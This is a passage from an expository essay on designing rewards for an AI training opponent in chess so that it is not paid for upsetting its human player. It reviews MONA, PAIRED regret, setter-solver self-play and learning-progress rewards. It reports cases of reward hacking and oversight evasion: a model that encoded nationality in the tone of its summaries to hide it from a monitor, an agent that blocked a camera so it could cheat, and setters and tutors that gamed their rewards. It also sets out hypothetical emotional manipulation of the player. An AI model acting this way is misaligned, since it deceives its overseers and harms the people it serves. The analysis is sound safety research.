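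But this protection depends on the invented error rates, in which anger adds more errors in routine positions than in hard ones. If anger instead raised both error rates by a fifth, the gap between them would widen when she was upset. C would earn about 2.5 points against a player who started upset, so spoiling her mood between games would increase C's reward even under the full formula. It would be safer to fill in the mood she would have had if she had never met this opponent, but that is harder to estimate because it is a more remote counterfactual.

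The designer also needs to choose the default action carefully. If the neutral opponent takes a full minute over every obvious move, the default mood will include the boredom this causes. The training opponent will then get credit for errors that a bored player makes in its positions. This rewards it for choosing positions where boredom causes the most errors, though not for boring the player.

### Gaming the definition of emotion

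A path-specific objective ignores only the routes that the designer has marked as delicate. If the designer marks anger but not boredom or overconfidence, the opponent is still rewarded for errors caused by boredom or overconfidence. It is also rewarded for an anxious player's blunders in time trouble if the designer treats her remaining time as part of the position.

A definition of emotional states can also be too broad. If it includes greed, the opponent gets no credit for exposing a player's habit of grabbing pawns. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call the choice of what to treat as delicate "a complicated ethical decision" and add that psychological states can be hard to observe.

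An opponent can also exploit poor observation of the player's emotions. If the player admits to being upset in only 60 of the 90 games in which C upsets her, the designer will count 40 of the 100 games as calm, even though she was upset in 30 of them. Those 40 games average 10.75 errors, so C's estimated direct effect rises from 2.1 to more than 7, well above A's. An opponent trained on this estimate would learn to upset people in ways they don't notice or don't like to admit, perhaps with sarcastic compliments instead of insults.

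### Short credit windows

A cruder way to reduce the reward for upsetting the player is to credit the opponent only for errors in the few moves after its action. A fork usually works at once, but a taunt on move 10 may upset the player until move 30, so most of the errors it causes will not count.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analysed how the length of this window affects incentives to influence people. Their models include a person's cognitive state, which covers emotions as well as beliefs and preferences. In one example, an AI system can show a man conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first exposure, so the system loses 100 points, but the exposure changes him, and he then values each further one at 100 points. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, it gains by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.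 A taunt that lowers the opponent's reward now and raises it later has the same structure.

In chess, a taunt can start to earn reward at once. In the neutral opponent's mixture of positions, the invented player averages 0.085 errors a move when calm and 0.275 when upset, a difference of 0.19. A taunt that upsets her for 20 moves would therefore add about 3.8 errors, whereas an honest plan that takes five moves to replace a routine position with a fork would add 0.35.

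| Credit window | Extra errors credited to the taunt | Extra errors credited to the plan's first move |
|---|---|---|
| 20 moves | 3.8 | 0.35 |
| 5 moves | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 1 move | 0.19 | 0 |

Shortening the window from 20 moves to one cuts the reward for taunting by 95%, but also removes all reward for starting the plan. The opponent would still learn to taunt, and it would set up only forks that were one move away. Carroll and colleagues likewise conclude that shortening the horizon is a useful but imperfect remedy, and warn that it can create other incentives to influence people. They also compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious, often so cautious that the best action was to do nothing.

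### Adding an overseer's foresight

The opponent needs some other reason to make the first move of a good plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to supply it through an overseer's judgment. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system is myopic because training considers only the reward for its next action and ignores everything that happens later. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer rates each action by how useful it seems for the future:

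reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

Because the overseer rates each action before seeing its consequences, the system can learn a long plan only if each step makes sense to the overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues used causal diagrams like the one for path-specific objectives to prove that a system trained this way has no control incentive over later states and rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates control incentives over all of them.

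In one of the three tests of MONA, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. The data were artificial, and nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality from a monitor by encoding it in tone. It described the same finances more favourably or more doubtfully, then used the tone to decide. MONA prevented this because the rewriting step earned no reward from the decision.

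In another test, the model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivially easy tests. MONA produced lower measured scores but better programs. The third test was a grid world in which an agent was supposed to push only one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in.

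A training opponent that taunts now and benefits from the player's errors later follows a plan of the same kind. With MONA, a chess coach might rate each of the opponent's actions by how well it steers the game towards the player's weaknesses. The coach would approve of the first move of a plan to set up a fork but give no reward for a taunt. This could reverse the result in the one-move row of the table, where the taunt earned 0.19 and the plan earned nothing.

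The taunt would still earn its 0.19, because MONA doesn't prevent a system from gaming its reward in a single step. If a taunt makes the player blunder on her next move, the opponent gets credit for the blunder. The coach could subtract points for taunts, but would have to notice them first, and a long pause or a needlessly humiliating sacrifice is easy to miss. The designer could instead drop the immediate reward and reward the opponent only for the coach's approval. The opponent would then gain nothing directly from the player's errors, but its reward would depend entirely on the coach's judgment.

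Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that the opponent would also have an incentive to influence that judgment. For instance, if it can explain its moves, it might learn to describe needling the player as psychological training.

### When approval depends on results

The coach's ratings have to reflect whether an action looks like good teaching, regardless of how many errors follow. Adjusting them according to how many errors each action led to would bring the problem back. In the loan test, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with the results of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the fixed copy through the tone of its summaries. A coach who approved of whatever had produced errors in earlier games would end up approving of provocation, perhaps without realising it.

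A human coach can't rate as many moves as reinforcement learning needs, so in practice a program would have to imitate the coach. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this kind of learned approval in the camera world. In the original project's reference results, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating and 99.9% intended behaviour. With Heath's best learned approval, the agent also didn't cheat, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time.

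This was a small pilot. Training ran for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most versions were run only once. Heath cautions that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have produced either good behaviour or cheating. So there is reasonable evidence that MONA works with a reliable overseer in simple settings, but very little evidence on whether an imitation of a coach would be good enough.

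### Honest plans that stop paying

Even with a good coach, MONA can fail to reward a training opponent for legitimate plans that take a long time to work. An opponent might exchange queens on move 12 because the player handles rook endings badly and one will arrive around move 40. Other plans take several games, such as letting the player win with an unsound attack until she relies on it, then showing her the refutation. A short credit window gives no reward for either plan, and the coach's approval restores the reward only if the coach understands what the opponent is doing.

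A coach can probably see the point of heading for a rook ending. But the opponent may have discovered that this player goes wrong 15 moves after a certain pawn exchange, for reasons that no human has noticed. The coach would see no point in the exchange and so would not approve it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues similarly argue that MONA would have struggled to learn "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Losing the ability to find weaknesses that coaches overlook is serious, because it is one of the main reasons to build a training opponent.

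They suggest a compromise in which training counts rewards over a set number of steps and relies on approval for anything beyond that. In the camera world, a longer horizon made the agent better at its task but also more likely to block the camera. Even with very noisy approval, they could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating. A training opponent may not have such a horizon. In the chess example, the taunt earns more than the fork plan at every horizon, so the designer would still have to rely on the coach to recognise taunts and mark them down.

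## Comparing the player with a reference player

Some errors reveal little about a player because almost anyone would have made them. An opponent can collect such errors just by making the game dangerous for everybody. A designer can correct for this by counting an error only to the extent that a comparable player would have avoided it. The designer gives the same positions to a reference player, who may be a person or a program, and rewards the opponent for the gap between the two results. This gap is the learner's regret:

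regret = learner's errors − reference player's errors

Suppose the reference player errs in 20% of fork positions and 5% of routine ones, while the invented chess player, when calm, errs in 40% and 5% of them. Each fork position then adds 0.2 to the regret and each routine position adds nothing, so the opponent no longer gains by prolonging a game with routine positions. It also gains nothing from positions in which both players would err 60% of the time.

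The reference player should be somewhat stronger than the learner. A reference player of equal strength would probably miss just as many forks, so the opponent would get no reward for exposing a weakness typical of that level. The learner's own calm play would not work as the reference either, because the regret would then include only the errors that provocation adds.

### Three agents in a maze

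*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known regret reward. Its method, PAIRED, trains three programs together. The protagonist is the learner, the antagonist is the reference player, and the adversary designs the tasks. In the main experiment, the tasks were mazes and each round had four steps.

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the starting point, the goal and then the walls, one at a time.
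2. The protagonist and the antagonist each try the maze several times.
3. The training procedure calculates the regret, which is the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives the same number with a minus sign.

Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns 0. An impossible maze gives a regret of 0 − 0 = 0, and a maze that both agents solve gives 1 − 1 = 0. The adversary earns a reward only if the antagonist succeeds where the protagonist fails. If quick solutions also earn a bonus, the antagonist scores more in easier mazes, so the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

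Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist's worst regret over all possible mazes is as small as it can be if training settles at a point where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. They acknowledge that training several agents together doesn't always settle.

The researchers compared PAIRED with random mazes and with a "minimax" adversary, which received more reward the worse the protagonist did. This adversary, the maze equivalent of an opponent rewarded for every error the player makes, learned to build mazes with unreachable goals. The researchers then tested the protagonists on mazes designed by people. In one called Labyrinth, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, the minimax agents in 10% and the agents trained on random mazes in none. In a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

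In a second experiment, an adversary could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers stopped limiting the strength of the pushes, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED adversary left the task possible.

### How well regret finds learnable tasks

True regret compares the learner's result with the best possible result, which a designer rarely knows. PAIRED uses the antagonist's result instead, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the antagonist can end up with nothing to learn from, which makes the regret estimate poor. Training a new expert for every task is an alternative, but it takes a lot of compute.

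Many later methods have no second agent. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) describes one that generates tasks at random and keeps those with the highest estimated regret, based partly on how far the learner's results exceed its own predictions. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked two such estimates on 2,500 navigation tasks for a simulated robot. They wanted to know whether the estimates picked out tasks that the robot could solve sometimes but not always, which they measured with a learnability score:

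learnability = p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success

Learnability is highest when the success rate is 50%. One of the regret estimates had no correlation with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. The other had a weak correlation with learnability but was also high for tasks the robot had already mastered. In four environments, agents that Rutherford and colleagues trained directly on the most learnable tasks did better than agents trained by earlier methods.

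Regret itself worked better than the estimates of it. When the researchers included only solvable tasks, the failure rate was a near-exact measure of regret and worked about as well as learnability. It did badly when they included unsolvable tasks, because it favoured those tasks. This suggests that a designer can reasonably count failures after removing the ones unrelated to skill, but removing them is the hard part for a training opponent.

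Even when regret is measured exactly, it can be high on the wrong tasks. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that chance or hidden information can leave some regret that practice cannot remove. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that an adversary can get stuck on such tasks, and the learner then stops improving even though it could still learn from other tasks.

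A player's temper could have the same effect. Suppose the invented player learns to handle forks as well as the reference player does. Opponent A, which sets up 10 forks without provoking her, then earns a regret of 0. Opponent C sets up the same forks and also provokes her. If anger still adds 10 percentage points to her error rate in fork positions and 20 in routine ones, and the reference player stays calm, C earns a regret of 7. Upsetting her therefore still earns a reward after she has improved and there are no weaknesses left to find.

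Learnability doesn't solve this problem either. If p is her chance of avoiding an error, anger raises the learnability of a routine position from about 0.05 to 0.19, because a position she normally handles well becomes one she handles only sometimes. The scores over a game add up to 3.8 for A, 7.6 for B (which provokes her but sets up only 2 forks) and 8.1 for C. This is the same ranking as a plain count of errors gives.

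### Why regret still pays for provocation

PAIRED gives no reward for an impossible maze because it defeats both agents. An insult may affect only one of them. If the reference player is a program that can't be upset, its expected errors are 3.5 in the positions set by A or C and 2.3 in those set by B. The regret is then:

- A: 5.5 − 3.5 = 2.0
- B: 10.5 − 2.3 = 8.2
- C: 12.5 − 3.5 = 9.0

Regret strengthens the relative incentive to provoke. C earns a little over twice as much as A under a plain count and 4.5 times as much under regret, because subtracting the reference player's errors removes most of A's reward but a much smaller share of C's.

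The designer could also provoke the reference player with the same messages and pauses. The result depends on how easily the reference player gets upset. The table gives their error rates in fork and routine positions after provocation. The rates against A stay at 20% and 5% because A provokes nobody.

| Reference player | Error rates when provoked | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be upset | 20% and 5% | 2.0 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
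| Half as easily upset as the learner | 25% and 15% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Equally easily upset | 30% and 25% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| One and a half times as easily upset | 35% and 35% | 2.0 | −3.5 | −1.5 |

C earns the same reward as A only if provocation adds the same number of errors for the player and the reference player. If the reference player is harder to upset, C still earns more than A, and if the reference player is easier to upset, C earns less.

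Matching two people's tempers in this way would be difficult, and it isn't enough for provocation to raise both players' error rates in the same proportion. If it raised both by a fifth, the learner would make 6.6 errors against C and the reference player 4.2, so C would earn 2.4, still more than A.

Even if the reference player and the learner react similarly on average, the opponent can still find taunts that upset the learner more. Suppose it tries ten taunts. Nine upset both players equally and earn it 2.0 each. The tenth mocks the learner for a fork she missed last week, which means nothing to the reference player, and earns 9.0. Training will reinforce the tenth, so the correction would teach the opponent to make its taunts more personal, which could be worse for the learner than generic rudeness.

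The learner and the reference player may also have different reasons to be upset in the same position. Their games would diverge as soon as they chose different moves, so the reference player has to be given each position from the learner's game as it arises. The reference player doesn't share the learner's annoyance at having just lost a knight, for instance, and knows they have no stake in the result. Both differences would tend to keep the reference player calmer than the learner, which would again reward the opponent for upsetting the learner.

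Using an artificial reference player means no second person has to be insulted, but the artificial player has to get upset realistically, and the published networks don't distinguish calm play from upset play. Training it as PAIRED trains its antagonist would make its reactions less realistic. The antagonist's reward rises with regret, so the reference player would learn to ignore taunts and make fewer errors of every kind. If it stopped making errors, regret would equal the learner's error count, which is the original reward.

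### When one language model sets problems for another

Since 2025, researchers have trained many pairs of language models in which one, the setter, writes problems and the other, the solver, tries to answer them. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) explains the reward used by R-Zero, one of the best-known systems. R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If a share p of the solver's attempts give that answer, the setter's reward is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest when the solver is counted as right about half the time.

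With R-Zero's reward, a training opponent facing the invented chess player would earn exactly the plain count of errors. She never errs more than half the time, even when upset, so the smaller of the two numbers is always her error rate. The reward looks safer than rewarding failure because a hopeless problem should earn little, but she never errs often enough for that to apply.

R-Zero's problems also became less reliable during training, as the share of presumed answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 72% to 61%, for VisPlay, a system that generates questions about images.

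Setters have found several ways to earn rewards without writing useful problems. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a setter wrote short programs and a solver had to predict their output. Without a check on the programs, the setter drifted towards ones whose output depended on incidental details, such as how the computer ordered a set or displayed a decimal. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a setter wrote mathematical theorems for a solver to prove. The setter began to write conclusions nearly ten times as long as those of the target theorems, and over 80% of them joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the targets. The solver could prove many of these theorems, but proving them did little to help it prove the targets.

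*CompassPlay* (2026) rewarded a setter for theorems whose proofs would train the solver in the same direction as the proof of an example theorem. The setter could see the example, and by the 75th round 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies of it. The researchers reduced the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much each theorem differed from the example.

The closest parallel to a taunt is a long hint in *G-Zero* (2026), where a setter writes a question with a hint and earns more if the hint changes the solver's response. *G-Zero* penalizes length to keep the setter from changing responses just by being wordy. A long hint, like an insult, can change how someone answers without making the question harder.

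### Checking the problem before paying for it

The most successful remedy has been to reject bad problems before using them. Pu and colleagues ran each program twice and accepted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. The solver's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% with this check, but fell below 1% without it under all four combinations of rewards, including those based on the program's real output. In a repeat of the experiment using a simple language whose programs always have one definite output, training without the check did not collapse as long as the solver's reward used the true answer.

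Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, built a similar check into the setter's reward:

setter's reward = solver's failure rate if a verifier accepts the problem and its answer, and 0 otherwise

For calculus problems, the verifier was a program that could check an integral by differentiating it. After three rounds, the solver's success rate on competition integrals rose from 28.8% to 51.0%, compared with 30.5% for R-Zero. For general mathematics, where no exact check was available, a language model acted as the judge, and the solver's average score still rose from 56.8% to 69.0%.

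Checks that depend on judgment can have smaller effects. Bailey and colleagues used a language model to mark down theorems that were convoluted or irrelevant to the targets. This stopped the drift towards long conclusions, but the estimated share of target theorems that the solver would eventually prove rose only from 65.5% to 67.1%. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point gain is only just large enough to take seriously. Other systems give the setter real problems to work from to prevent drift. *D²Evo* (2026), for example, picks problems that the current solver sometimes gets right.

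Selvendran and Zhang instead compared several solvers, the closest of these methods to using a reference player. They gave each problem to two copies of one model, set to different levels of randomness, and to a smaller model from another family. The setter earned an extra reward when the solvers' most common answers differed. After one round of training, the new solver scored 1.34 points higher than R-Zero's on competition mathematics and 0.60 points lower on easier problems. But rewarding disagreement would be a poor choice for a training opponent. If an insult upset one of three players and changed her move, the opponent would earn more than if all three had stayed calm and agreed.

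### From language models to people

Chess avoids some of the problems that setters caused, because the rules guarantee that every position is legal and an engine supplies the right answer. An opponent therefore can't get much reward from faulty questions. The opponent could still drift towards bizarre positions that the player would never meet in her normal games, much as Bailey and colleagues' setter drifted towards convoluted theorems. A coach or a program could mark such positions down.

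The case for checking before rewarding also seems to apply here. A designer could leave out every error that follows a provocation, instead of looking for a reward that handles those errors correctly. But nobody has a test for provocation as reliable as checking an integral by differentiating it, and even a few missed provocations may matter. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that failed their check, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, although its test results held up until a much larger share got through. That solver was rewarded for agreement between its own answers, so a training opponent with an engine as judge may be less sensitive to such misses.

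None of these experiments tested provocation itself. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) says that the language models it used as simulated students lack the emotional states of human learners. A frozen solver can also attempt the same problem ten times without the first attempt affecting the tenth, whereas a person remembers the problem and may still be annoyed if the opponent annoyed her the first time.

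Not training the opponent is one of the simplest precautions, and it may suit people better than it suited the models. Bailey and colleagues tried this with the setter, which kept it from learning to game its reward. The solver did better than with no setter, but it soon mastered the problems the setter could write, so it did worse than with a setter that kept learning. A person improves much more slowly than a language model in training. A designer could therefore check an opponent for provocation, stop training it while the player practises against it, and train and check it again only when the player has outgrown it.

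## Paying for what the player learns

The rewards discussed so far pay an opponent for finding weaknesses, whether or not the player ever overcomes them. Regret even falls as she catches up with the reference player. A designer could instead test her before and after a period of training and reward the opponent for her improvement, or learning progress:

learning progress = error rate in the first test − error rate in the second test

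If the invented chess player errs in 40% of fork positions in the first test and 30% in the second, the opponent earns 10 points. Errors in the training games don't count, so an opponent that taunts her during a game gains nothing directly from the blunders that follow.

### Following the learning curve

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, used this kind of reward to train neural networks. A Teacher program repeatedly picks a task from a list, a Student network practises it, and the Teacher sees only the Student's score:

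Teacher's reward = latest score on the task − score the last time the Student practised it

The Teacher keeps a running average of this reward for each task and mostly picks the task with the largest average. When the Student has mastered a task, the Student's score on it stops rising and the Teacher moves on.

When the Student had to learn to add numbers of up to nine digits, the method beat the best hand-designed sequence of tasks. When the two numbers could differ in length, the hand-designed sequence was hard to beat, and even choosing tasks at random worked well. In the video game Minecraft, a Student that practised only the hardest maze made no progress, but Students that followed either the Teacher's choices or a hand-designed sequence learned to solve it. The researchers averaged only three runs of each method.

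Neural networks often forget old tasks while learning new ones. Matiisen and colleagues therefore ignored the sign of the average, so the Teacher also returned to tasks on which the Student was getting worse. This helped almost every version of the method. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) gives a similar formula for artificial agents, in which a fall in performance counts as much as a rise.

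Absolute progress is sensible for choosing what to practise, because a falling score suggests that the Student needs more practice. But a training opponent rewarded for absolute progress would earn points for making the player worse. Suppose the opponent teaches her nothing and upsets her before every second test, so that her error rates in fork positions over five tests are 40%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 40%. The opponent would earn 0 points for ordinary learning progress but 40 for absolute progress. An opponent that steadily taught her until her error rate fell from 40% to 30% would earn 10 points under either measure.

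### Human learners and simulated ones

Matiisen and colleagues cite the use of ZPDES, a 2015 algorithm, with primary school pupils as an example of rewarding learning progress. *Hierarchical Multi-Armed Bandits for the Concurrent Intelligent Tutoring of Concepts and Problems* (2024) describes the algorithm as trying to give each student problems just within reach.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports the largest recent trial with people, involving 770 students from ten Taipei high schools. They all took the same five-month Python course with the same chatbot tutor. Half solved problems in a fixed order, and an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half. The algorithm estimated a student's current mastery, simulated many sequences of problems and picked the one with the best predicted result. In a written exam without digital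 devices, the students with personalised sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008). The algorithm planned for predicted mastery and didn't receive the exam results as a reward, so the trial is stronger evidence for choosing problems to improve learning than for training an opponent with measured learning as its reward.

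Two other studies measured human learning to evaluate tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) measured how much students' scores rose after tutoring and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors on material for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, checked whether students could answer the first question of the next unit. After help from LearnLM, an AI tutor under human supervision, 66.2% answered correctly, versus 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the two may be equally good.

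Systems that train directly on a measure of progress have mostly used artificial learners, which, unlike players, could not get angry before a test. *UCO* (2025) rewards a tutor partly for raising a fixed student model's confidence in correct answers. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), a language model agent predicts its own learning progress and uses the predictions to choose goals, including ones it has never tried. A training opponent could use similar predictions to reduce the number of tests a player has to take, but they would need checking for the same reasons as a calm-play model. *The Assistance Dilemma* trained maths tutors on how much better a simulated student did after a conversation.

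### Upsetting the player before the first test

Learning progress is measured as the improvement between two tests, so an opponent can raise it by making the player do worse on the first. Suppose the tests contain only fork positions, and the hypothetical player makes mistakes in 40% of them when calm and 50% when upset. Real teaching lowers both rates by 10 percentage points.

| What the opponent does | First test | Second test | Reward |
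|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches her and leaves her calm | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Upsets her before the first test and teaches nothing | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| Upsets her before the first test, then teaches her | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Teaches her but upsets her before the second test | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The second opponent gets as much reward as the first without teaching her anything. An opponent that can teach gets the most reward by also upsetting her at the start. It has an incentive to be pleasant before the second test, so a designer who looks only at the end of training might conclude that it treats her well.

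This reward can be more sensitive to provocation than a plain count of errors, because learning is slow and moods can change in minutes. If being upset raised her error rates by only a fifth, as the Pepper experiment loosely suggests, the second opponent would still earn 8 points. Broader tests can increase this sensitivity. In a test with 4 fork positions and 36 routine ones, teaching her would prevent 0.4 errors, while letting her calm down would prevent 7.6.

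*The Assistance Dilemma* avoids the problem by testing the simulated student before any conversation and storing the result, so the tutor can't change it. A designer can likewise test the player before she meets the opponent. But the player should keep improving for months, and an opponent rewarded only at the end will learn very slowly, so the designer will want to test the player along the way too.

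A series of tests is fairly safe if each result ends one period and begins the next. Matiisen and colleagues point out that the intermediate scores cancel when the changes are added up. With three tests:

(first − second) + (second − third) = first − third

If the opponent upsets the player before the second test, it loses 10 points in one period and regains them in the next. It gains nothing overall, provided that training gives both periods equal weight.

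Several changes that look reasonable break this protection. If the designer treats negative progress as zero, the opponent keeps the 10 points from the player's recovery but loses nothing for her earlier fall. Replacing the opponent between periods has a similar effect, because the new opponent can benefit from anger that the old one caused. Giving the player a fresh first test at the start of each period also lets the opponent benefit from upsetting her just before the test.

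Scaling gains can also reward an opponent for upsetting the player. *The Assistance Dilemma* divides a gain by the room for improvement but leaves a loss unscaled. Applied to a series of tests, this would subtract 0.10 from the opponent's reward when the player's success rate fell from 60% to 50%, then add 0.20 when it returned to 60%. The opponent could therefore collect 0.10 each time it upset her and let her recover. The tutors in the original experiment couldn't exploit this because the first score was fixed.

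### Teaching only what the test measures

An opponent with access to the test positions can teach the player only those positions. If she memorises the answers to the test's 20 fork puzzles, her error rate on the test may fall from 40% to 0, although she still misses forks in her games. Schools have responded similarly to pressure to raise scores. *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (Macartney, 2015) cites studies that found them moving resources from untested to tested subjects, exempting disadvantaged students from tests, and cheating.

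The usual remedy is to use new problems in the second test. *The Assistance Dilemma* used 8,671 pairs of maths problems that shared a structure but had different numbers or a different story. The tutor discussed one problem, and the simulated student then tried the other. The researchers also hid everything the tutor had said, so only what the student had written could help.

Even this didn't stop a small tutor model from giving away answers. When rewarded only for the student's gain, the model gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Doing so no longer raised the reward much, but it didn't lower it either, so training did little to discourage it. Adding a separate penalty for giving away solutions or stating false facts cut the rate to 31%, while the student's gain stayed nearly the same (0.25 with the penalty, 0.23 without). Each version was trained only once.

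A training opponent could keep a habit of taunting for the same reason. If the player calms down before each test and learns as much as they would have without the taunts, taunting neither raises nor lowers the opponent's reward for the player's learning progress.

The opponent can also choose skills that improve quickly. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) measured how much trainee tutors learned from short lessons. Scores on reacting to students' errors rose by 25.2%, while scores on three other skills rose by only 1.4% to 2.1%, probably because the trainees already scored between 0.92 and 0.98 out of 1 on them. An opponent that chooses the skills would avoid those the player has almost mastered, which is usually sensible, but it would also avoid an important weakness that takes months to fix.

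*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes two related faults in Teachers that follow absolute learning progress. They can keep returning to a task the Student has nearly mastered, because the score on it still changes slightly. They can also waste time on a task the Student can't begin to learn until it has learned an easier one. A designer can reduce these problems by deciding in advance which skills matter, how much each should count and which must come first.

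If the opponent chooses which skill to be scored on after seeing the player's first test, it can also earn reward without teaching or provoking her. Suppose she errs 40% of the time in each of ten kinds of position, and the test has 40 positions of each kind. By chance, her highest error rate will typically be about 52%. If the opponent chooses that skill, her error rate will probably fall back towards 40% in the next test, and the opponent will earn about 12 points even though she has learned nothing. The designer can let the opponent see her mistakes and plan its teaching around them, but should then measure her starting level with a separate test.

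### Holding back progress

If the opponent earns a bonus whenever the player beats a target based on her last result, it can earn more by teaching her slowly. Suppose it earns one bonus each time her error rate falls by at least 5 percentage points. Cutting the rate from 40% to 30% in one period earns it one bonus, but spreading the same teaching over two periods earns it two. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people hold back because good results now make later targets harder.

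Macartney looked for this effect in North Carolina, where from the 1996–97 school year staff received a bonus if their school beat a target based on its students' earlier scores. He compared schools that end at grade five with schools that continue to grade eight. Higher grade-five scores raise the target for the same students in grade six. A school that continues to grade eight has to meet that higher target itself, but teachers in a school that ends at grade five can push their oldest students freely because the next school has to meet it.

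The two kinds of school differed in other ways, such as how rural they were, so he also compared grades. He calculated how much grade-five scores changed after the reform, took the difference in this change between the two kinds of school, and subtracted the same difference for grade four. This would cancel out anything that affected both grades equally.

After the reform, grade-five scores rose in schools that ended at grade five, six or eight. They rose more in the grade-five schools than in the grade-eight schools, by 4.7% to 5.9% of a standard deviation. The difference from the grade-six schools was 3.9% to 5.6% in the versions that adjusted for students' backgrounds. When Macartney left out schools that had changed which grades they taught, the difference from grade-eight schools grew, but the difference from grade-six schools was no longer statistically significant. He attributes more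 than half of the effect to effort and much of the rest to principals moving teachers between grades. He inferred this from test scores and teaching assignments because he had no direct measure of effort.

A training opponent whose reward covers several tests could learn to hold back in the same way, though we can't tell from the study how strongly. Rewarding ordinary learning progress removes most of the incentive to hold back, because a gain of 10 points in one period earns the same as gains of 5 points in each of two. In Macartney's model, the general condition for removing the incentive is that the target rises only as much as today's success will raise the next score. If the target rises more than that, success now leads to a penalty later.

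If the player forgets some of what she learns, an opponent can still earn more reward by delaying its teaching until just before the last test. Suppose she loses half of any improvement by the next test. An opponent that lowers her error rate by 10 points in the first of two periods ends with a total reward of 5, while one that waits until the second period earns 10. A designer can make this harder by not fixing the time of the last test in advance, or by testing her again some time after training has ended.

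### Making the tests harder to manipulate

Testing the player when she is calm both times prevents the simplest trick. As with the calm baseline, this means testing her away from the opponent, after any anger has faded. If the designer treats composure as part of the skill, the tests can include a crowd or a short clock, as long as both tests include it. These precautions help even if they work imperfectly. If the opponent can still leave her upset during a fifth of the first test, her error rate will be 42% instead of 40%, and the opponent will gain 2 points instead of the 10 it would gain if she were upset throughout.

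Someone other than the opponent should run the tests. The tester can choose the dates without telling the opponent, which makes it harder for the opponent to upset the player at the right moment or to teach forks only the day before. The tester can also keep the positions secret. In *StudentBench*, the tutors saw which questions a student got wrong on the first test but never saw the second test's questions, so they could address the student's weaknesses without teaching the answers.

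New positions have to be as difficult as the old ones. *The Assistance Dilemma* rejected new problems if the simulated student's success rate on them differed too much from its rate on the originals. A chess designer could rearrange the pieces, check with an engine that the fork still works, and match the share of legal moves that are blunders. The designer could also give half the players one set first and the other half the other set, so that any remaining difference in difficulty averages out.

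A test some weeks later shows whether the player has retained what she learned. In an invented example, one opponent drills her until her error rate falls from 40% to 20%, but a month later it is back up to 36%. Another opponent lowers it from 40% to 30%, and a month later it is 31%. An immediate test would give the first opponent twice the reward of the second (20 points against 10), while a delayed test would give it less than half (4 against 9). Incentives can produce lasting improvement. *Teacher Performance and Accountability Incentives* (Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic, 2018) estimates that the extra effort teachers make in response to incentives raises their students' future scores as well as their current ones, though by less than teachers' ability does.

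Delayed tests also reward behaviour whose benefits take time to appear. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, each conversation covered one problem, and the tutor stopped asking the student to work independently during training. The researchers think this happened because independent work helps with later problems, which the reward didn't cover. An opponent judged by a test after every session might similarly stop letting the player find her own plans.

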